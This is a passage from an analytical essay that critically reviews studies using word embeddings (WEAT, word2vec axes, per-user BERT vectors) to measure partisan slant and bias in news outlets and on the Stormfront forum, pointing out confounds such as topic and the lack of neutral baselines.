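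The expectation is also an assumption. It comes from psychological research in which conservatives reported more prejudice against groups that challenge traditional values, and it holds only if news outlets have the same biases as people who share their politics. Spliethöver and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. The small gaps could mean that WEAT misses a real difference between the outlets, or that the outlets differ little in the associations that WEAT measures. The averaged vectors could also depend so heavily on BERT's original training, which is the same for both groups, that the articles barely affect them.

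WEAT might miss the difference in perspective between two articles that the researchers quote as examples of possible gender bias. In the *Western Journal*, a conservative site, a writer urges parents to teach their daughters "biblical womanhood" and root out feminism. In HuffPost, a woman describes leaving her marriage after falling in love with another woman, and finding relationships without predetermined roles. The writers have opposite views of what women should do, but both mention women alongside marriage or children. The gender test compares how strongly men and women are associated with career and family words, so both articles could strengthen the association of women with family.

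Differences in topic could also hide or create a gap. Spliethöver and colleagues kept articles of every kind to avoid selection bias. An outlet with a large lifestyle section will therefore have different gender associations from one that publishes mostly politics, regardless of either outlet's views on women. Even a reliable gap would describe only two large collections of articles, each by many writers at many outlets.

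### HuffPost's nuts and Breitbart's

Spinde and colleagues tried to find biased words directly. They reasoned that a loaded word would occur in more varied contexts across outlets than a neutral one, so its vectors in the HuffPost and Breitbart embeddings should differ more. Two embeddings trained separately have unrelated directions, however, so a word's vectors can't be compared as they stand. The researchers therefore learned a matrix M that moves the HuffPost vectors as close as possible to the Breitbart ones, and calculated for each word

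similarity = cos(M × HuffPost vector, Breitbart vector)

They took 87 words for divisive issues, such as *taxes* and *immigration*, looked through the twenty nearest neighbours of each, and picked out words that express a strong opinion. Four student volunteers checked the selection.

The results did not support the hypothesis. The biased words had a median similarity of 0.60, slightly higher than the 0.56 for the whole shared vocabulary. A longer list of biased words from earlier research on Wikipedia had a median of 0.52. After the researchers adjusted for word frequency, the words on this list were barely further apart than others.

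One explanation is that the two sides use loaded words in similar ways about different people. If HuffPost calls one politician a racist and Breitbart says the same of another, *racist* will appear near *accused* and *remarks* in both. Comparing the vectors for *racist* would hardly detect that the two outlets disagree about who deserves the word.

Spinde and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 words whose vectors differed most. Of these, 387 were names and 59 were abbreviations or noise. They judged that 172 of the remaining 554, or 31 per cent, could induce bias, though their conclusion gives the figure as about 25 per cent. They present this result as a sign that the approach works, but they did not judge a random sample of words in the same way, so the study does not show whether 31 per cent is high.

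Topic plausibly explains many of the differences. In the HuffPost embedding, the neighbours of *nut* were words for food, while in the Breitbart embedding they included *horrid* and *hater*. HuffPost presumably published more recipes, so the different neighbours are not evidence that the two outlets hold different views of nuts.

Researchers can reduce the effect of topic by choosing articles on a single subject. *Partisan US News Media Representations of Syrian Refugees* (2023) uses several methods of text analysis to compare 47,388 articles about Syrian refugees. Left-leaning outlets tended to represent the refugees as child victims who were welcome in the United States, while right-leaning outlets tended to represent them as Islamic terrorists. Because all the articles are about Syrian refugees, coverage of unrelated subjects can't explain that contrast. The outlets may still have covered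 different events, such as a drowning or an attack, but choosing which events to cover is part of how an outlet frames refugees.

### Forty-seven outlets and their reputations

The best evidence that embeddings contain information about an outlet's politics comes from Rozado and al-Gharbi (2021), in *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms*. They collected 27 million news and opinion articles from 47 American outlets, and for the years 2015 to 2019 they trained a separate word2vec embedding on each outlet's articles. Then they built axes between political opposites, such as words for conservatives and words for liberals, and measured where positive and negative words fell on each axis. An outlet's score is the correlation

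score = r(label, cos(word, V_left − V_right))

where V_left and V_right are the average vectors of the two poles, and the label records whether a sentiment word is positive or negative. A positive score means that positive words lie closer to the left-wing pole.

The sentiment words were 526 personality traits. Rozado and al-Gharbi tried 19 lists and chose this one because its results agreed slightly better with outside ratings of the outlets. Choosing it for that reason would exaggerate the agreement a little, but the other lists gave similar results. Some of the six axes had general words such as *Republican* and *Democrat* at the poles, and others had the names of presidents, senators or journalists.

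Left-leaning outlets associated positive words with the left and negative ones with the right, and right-leaning outlets did the reverse. The scores correlated with AllSides' ratings of the outlets at more than 0.7. With 47 outlets, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.82, so the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it leaves about half of the variation between outlets unexplained.

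This is a much better test than assuming that outlets share the prejudices of their side, because it compares each outlet's score with an independent judgement of the same outlet. The raters' judgements may partly reflect an outlet's reputation. In one experiment that Rozado and al-Gharbi cite, people judged the same news content differently depending on whether it carried a CNN or a Fox label. But the embeddings contained no ratings, so the scores could agree with the ratings only if the articles differed.

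The articles differ in ways that don't depend on grammar. For copyright reasons, the researchers released the texts without 330 common words and shuffled the remaining words within a sliding window of ten so that nobody could read them. They report similar results from embeddings trained on the scrambled text. The link between the scores and the ratings therefore holds even when a reader can't tell who did what to whom. A partisan outlet's choice of words and stories is apparently enough to reveal its side, even when word order is ignored.

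The same result makes individual associations hard to interpret. In one prominent left-leaning outlet, *illegal* was strongly associated with conservatives. Rozado and al-Gharbi could not tell whether the outlet accused conservatives of breaking the law or reported how often conservatives talk about illegal immigration. Further calculation with these vectors would not settle the question, but a few minutes of reading the articles probably would.

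An outlet's negative associations with a group might express sympathy. If the outlet often describes the group as suffering, the embedding will place the group's name closer to words such as *victim*, which most sentiment lists count as negative. To check for this, the study compared the political axis with 357 pairs of positive and negative opposites, such as *unselfish* and *selfish*. In left-leaning outlets, most of the negative words nearest to conservatives described bad character or behaviour, such as *dishonest*, *hostile* and *unfit*. Right-leaning outlets associated liberals with *incompetent*, *crooked* and *evil*. Sympathy therefore explains little of the pattern, although the words could still come from quotations.

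Topic probably explains some of the association. An outlet that covers mostly Republican scandals will put Republican names near *dishonest* even if every report is accurate and sober. Since slant includes what an outlet covers as well as how, the score can still serve as a rough measure of slant, but not of tone or fairness. Like Haider and colleagues, Rozado and al-Gharbi had no neutral coverage to compare with, so a score of zero need not mean balance. Centrist outlets had milder versions of the left-leaning outlets' associations, which may mean that they lean left, or that Republicans made more bad news in those years. Outlets on both sides also reprint reports from agencies such as Reuters and Associated Press, whose own associations leaned slightly left. This may make right-leaning outlets look milder than their own journalism is.

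Trends over time can also have causes other than a change in journalists' perspective. In left-leaning outlets, political associations grew stronger between 1975 and 2019 on all three axes that could be followed that far back. But the set of outlets with articles available online also changed, and the more partisan ones may have articles only for recent years. Among 11 popular outlets with complete coverage since at least 2000, there was mild evidence of growing polarisation in the left-leaning ones and no significant result for the right-leaning ones. Even a real change could have come from politicians rather than journalists, because if one party's behaviour becomes more extreme, accurate reports about it will contain harsher words.

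Each of these scores combines a whole outlet's news and opinion pieces over five years, so it doesn't describe any single journalist or article. A reporter at a left-leaning newspaper may write nothing that leans left.

### Italians, actors and escalation

A correlation with outside ratings doesn't show that readers of the same texts would get the impression that a score implies. This is hard to test because the score describes a whole archive, which is too large for anyone to read. One study, for example, used 697,913 articles to measure how German news associated ethnic and religious groups with fear and admiration. In a later study by the same research group, *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed*, Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) instead extracted small sets of sentences that should produce a particular score and showed them to people.

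The researchers chose Italians, whom the archive portrayed in a balanced way, and looked for indirect associations. In one example, a sentence mentions an Italian actor who keeps personal matters private, and a separate sentence praises an actor's "admirable" performance. The word *actor* links Italians with *admirable*, though neither sentence calls Italians admirable. In a fear example, an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation, and a mayor in a separate sentence fears an escalation of violence. They assembled 347 such pairs for admiration, 347 for fear and 347 control pairs with neither association. They couldn't find enough sentences linking Italians with fear, so they took some about Spaniards and changed the nationality.

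Next, they confirmed that the sentences affected the score. They deleted every mention of Italians from the archive, inserted one of the three sets of sentences, and trained GloVe on the result 100 times. They then calculated the WEFAT score, using words for admiration and words for fear as the two attribute lists. The median score was positive with the admiration sentences and negative with the fear sentences. With the control sentences, it fell between the two, closer to the admiration median.

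Finally, 1,937 people each read 25 pairs from one of the sets. They rated how positively the sentences portrayed Italians, and how much admiration and fear the sentences expressed towards them. The ratings mostly followed the scores. Readers of the fear sentences found the portrayal much more negative than the other readers did, and readers of the admiration sentences found it more positive than the control group did. The set people read accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in ratings of positivity, 21 per cent in ratings of admiration and 16 per cent in ratings of fear. But readers did not rate the admiration sentences as expressing any less fear than the control sentences.

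This is the most direct evidence that an embedding score can correspond to an impression readers form, but it comes from favourable conditions. Müller and colleagues used an embedding axis to choose the words that linked the sentences, so they built the sets to differ as much as possible on the quantity being tested. Half of the sentences in the fear set contained words for fear, which may have influenced people's answers about Italians. Showing another group only the sentences that mention Italians would have separated the two effects. The experiment also had only three conditions, so it can't show whether anyone would notice a small difference between two newspapers' scores.

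Topic clearly differed between the conditions, and this may fully explain the result. The fear example is about political conflict, and the admiration example is about acting. The reporter who wrote that an Italian politician blamed the government expressed no opinion of Italians. If readers still thought the text portrayed Italians less favourably, both their impressions and the score reflected what Italians appeared next to. This supports using the score to study how news affects its audience, but it is a warning for research on what journalists believe, because the score could match readers' impressions even when both misrepresent the writer's views.

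Müller and colleagues describe such scores as properties of a corpus that can't be broken down into scores for single texts. They also warn that validating the method for one group in one archive doesn't validate it elsewhere.

### One vector per user

A corpus score also can't show whether all the writers share an association or only a few of them produce it. In *POLAR*, Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by giving each user a vector.

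One method assigns each user a unique token, such as a string of letters and digits, and puts it at the start of everything the user has posted. Training BERT a little further then gives the token a vector that reflects the words it appears with. An extra term in the training pulls this vector towards the average vector of the words in the user's posts. The WEFAT formula is then used to compare the token's vector with two lists of words.

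One study computed association scores for 1,140 Twitter accounts run by language models and 1,140 run by people. Scores on an axis from scams and finance to daily life separated the two groups with an area under the curve of 0.961, which means that the bot scored higher in about 96 per cent of random pairs of a bot and a human. An axis from toxic to civil language separated them less well, with an area of 0.868.

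This result shows that a user's vector can carry information about that user. It provides little evidence about perspective, because an account that posts about cryptocurrency and one that posts about breakfast differ in topic. Bento and colleagues attribute the result to style and topic, not to general toxicity.

The application to Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, comes closer to measuring attitudes. The researchers scored 2,082 users from a dataset of 10,568 sentences, or about five sentences per user. The table gives the average score on each axis and the share of users whose score was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. A positive score means the user's vector lies closer to the list named first.

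| Axis | Average score | Significant users |
|---|---|---|
| Racial slurs / neutral terms | 1.33 | 100% |
| Gender slurs / respectful terms | 1.32 | 100% |
| Incel jargon / relationships | 1.23 | 100% |
| Slurs for LGBTQ people / neutral terms | 0.71 | 100% |
| Violence / peace | 0.26 | 0% |
| Toxicity / civility | 0.03 | 0% |
| Negative / positive sentiment | −0.78 | 100% |

Every axis flags either all 2,082 users or none of them. A component that all the user vectors share would explain this pattern better than the users' own views. It is hard to believe that every user, in about five sentences each, revealed an affinity for racial slurs, gender slurs and the jargon of incels (men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners), and equally odd that all of them lay closer to positive words than to negative ones. The shared component might come from the forum's general vocabulary, or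 from the way BERT represents newly added tokens and rare words such as slurs. Scoring the tokens before any training, or after training on posts assigned to users at random, would help to find the cause.

The method produces a score for each author, but the significance tests on Stormfront identify no differences between authors. Bento and colleagues note that the forum has no labels for whole users to check the scores against. But people had already labelled each sentence in the data as hateful or not, and comparing each user's score with the share of their sentences labelled hateful would have been a useful start. Someone who came to the forum to argue against its members and quoted their slurs would be an especially good test case.

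The researchers also recalculated the scores after each post and found that some users moved steadily towards the slurs. They suggest that this could serve as an early warning of radicalisation. However, they selected the users who moved fastest, and in any large group some scores will rise by chance. A vector that starts almost untrained may also move towards the forum's typical language simply because it has been trained on more posts. Until someone compares these trajectories with independent evidence about the same people, a rising score isn't a sound reason to suspect anyone of becoming an extremist.
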